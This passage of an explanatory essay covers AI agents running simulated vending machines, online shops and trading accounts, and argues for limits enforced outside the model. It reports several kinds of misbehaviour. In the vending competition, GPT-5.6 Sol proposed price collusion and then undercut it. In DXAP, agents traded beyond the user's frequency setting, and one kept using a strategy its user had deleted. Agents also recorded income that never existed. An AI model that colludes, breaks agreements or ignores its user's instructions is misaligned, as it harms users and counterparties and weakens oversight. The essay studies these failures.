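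The simulation favours holding, because the share's value stays at $100 and other traders always bring the price back. Wang and Saxena partly addressed this by also testing a real 8% drop in value. Without limits, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners would have done better to hold. But an owner who has borrowed, as Archegos had, may not be able to hold.

### Running a vending machine for a year

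In a shop, the price of a mistake may appear only weeks later. The testing company Andon Labs created Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, it works as follows:

- The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It goes bankrupt if it misses ten days' fees.
- It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email and sets its own prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the day and the season.
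- Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent cannot take back a payment.
- Every million tokens the agent writes costs it $100, as much as 50 days of fees.

Suppose the agent spends $480 on its first order and the supplier never delivers. The remaining $20 covers ten days of fees, and after ten more days the business is bankrupt, even if the agent spends nothing on tokens. If it had spent $240, it would still have $260 to order from another supplier. If each supplier fails 10% of the time, splitting the money between two suppliers reduces the chance of having nothing to sell from 10% to 1%. The smaller order brings in less at first, but it keeps the shop in the safe set.

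Newer models have generally earned more, with exceptions. Futurism reported that in an early trial with a real kiosk in a newspaper's offices, the agent began with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Claude Opus 4.6 later did much better in Vending-Bench 2, beating GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor but behaved more honestly. A chart from an Andon Labs talk, described by AI Engineer (2026), also shows Claude Opus 4.7 finishing ahead of Claude Fable 5.

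In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took the lead with an average of $11,182 over five runs, according to TechFeed. That is 22 times the starting balance, but only about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI. The $63,000 does not come from people playing the game.

A competitive version of the vending simulation puts several agents' machines in the same place. Claude Opus 5 finished one round with about $7,000, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. An agent's prices and promises here also affect how its competitors behave later, which single-player scores cannot measure.

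Simulated online shops show similar gaps. *MerchantBench* (2026) tested eight models in 48 runs of a 365-day business based on almost 99,000 real product records. The agents performed substantially worse than the human baseline. In *RetailBench* (2026), even the models that survived finished far below the benchmark's reference policy in sales and net worth.

### Running out of money or losing track

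These agents fail in at least two ways that call for different remedies. An agent may have too little money left to recover, even though it understands its situation, or it may misunderstand its situation while it still has enough money.

The clearest cases of running out of money come from *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which 18 models each ran an online shop five times for a simulated year. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt by day 17 in two runs, because bills came due before the shop had received any revenue from its sales. Later profits could not have prevented this. Failures this early are also hard to blame on confusion that builds up over a year.

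The clearest examples of agents losing track of their state come from Barton and colleagues' trading records. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Other agents recorded income from funding payments on a platform that made none. Agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to earn less, though the correlation was weak and does not show that writing more notes reduced their earnings.

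An agent in Vending-Bench 2 inevitably loses some information. It can see about 69,000 tokens at a time but writes 60 to 100 million over the year, so the software repeatedly drops old text. The agent has tools for notes and reminders, but must decide what to record. If it forgets that an order is on its way, it may buy the same goods again and run short of cash. The final balance would then look like the result of poor money management, although the first error was failing to keep a record of the order.

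Many failures fit neither description. The agents that stated their distance to liquidation had both the money and the relevant number, and still chose the same position size. *RetailBench* attributes its agents' failures to gathering too little evidence, making shallow decisions and not following a consistent long-term policy. Only the lack of a consistent policy might be a memory problem.

Developers could find out why a run failed by restarting two copies of it from an earlier point. The agent in one copy would get a correct list of its cash, stock and unpaid bills before every decision, and the agent in the other would get more money but no list. If only the list prevents the failure, the original agent had lost track of what it had and owed, whereas if only the money does, it had taken on commitments it could not afford.

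### Better models or limits outside them

The shop results partly support the view that these problems will fade as models improve. Claude Opus 5 multiplied its money in Vending-Bench 2, and GPT-5.6 Sol increased its starting money about 14-fold in *E-Commerce Bench*. A stronger model may keep better records, notice a bad supplier sooner and hold more cash in reserve. But high earnings do not guarantee caution. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models in *E-Commerce Bench* but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud.

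The trading results give less support. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models of mid-2026 and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although one model cost about 25 times as much to run as another. The replay tested each decision separately, so it could have missed an advantage that builds up over many steps. Better judgement by each agent also might not prevent a crash if they all reached the same conclusion at once.

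The opposite view is that limits must sit outside the model, where its reasoning cannot override them. Wang and Saxena's freeze is the best evidence, since it worked with all three models regardless of why each one sold. Barton and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the liquidations in their study, and recommend that the trading software itself reduce leverage when volatility rises.

Instructions to the model can still be useful. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or risky markets, the share of its money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. The largest loss from a peak shrank by 9 points. This rule told the model what to do, whereas the DXAP agents only had to state a number and were not bound by it. But six comparisons don't guarantee that a model will always follow such a rule. In DXAP, users' written instructions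 often led agents to trade far more frequently than the frequency setting allowed, so agents may not follow a setting that the software does not enforce.

External limits on an agent can also fail. In one 48-hour period, a technical error left 24 of 35 new DXAP positions without the automatic exit orders meant to protect them. Barton and colleagues therefore want the software to open each position and its protection as a single order, so that neither can exist without the other.

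The two views partly answer different questions. A limit can keep an agent from ruin without making it good at its job. In Vending-Bench 2, software that blocked any payment that would take the balance below $200 would protect the shop from one bad supplier, but the agent would still have to work out what people want to buy and how much to charge.
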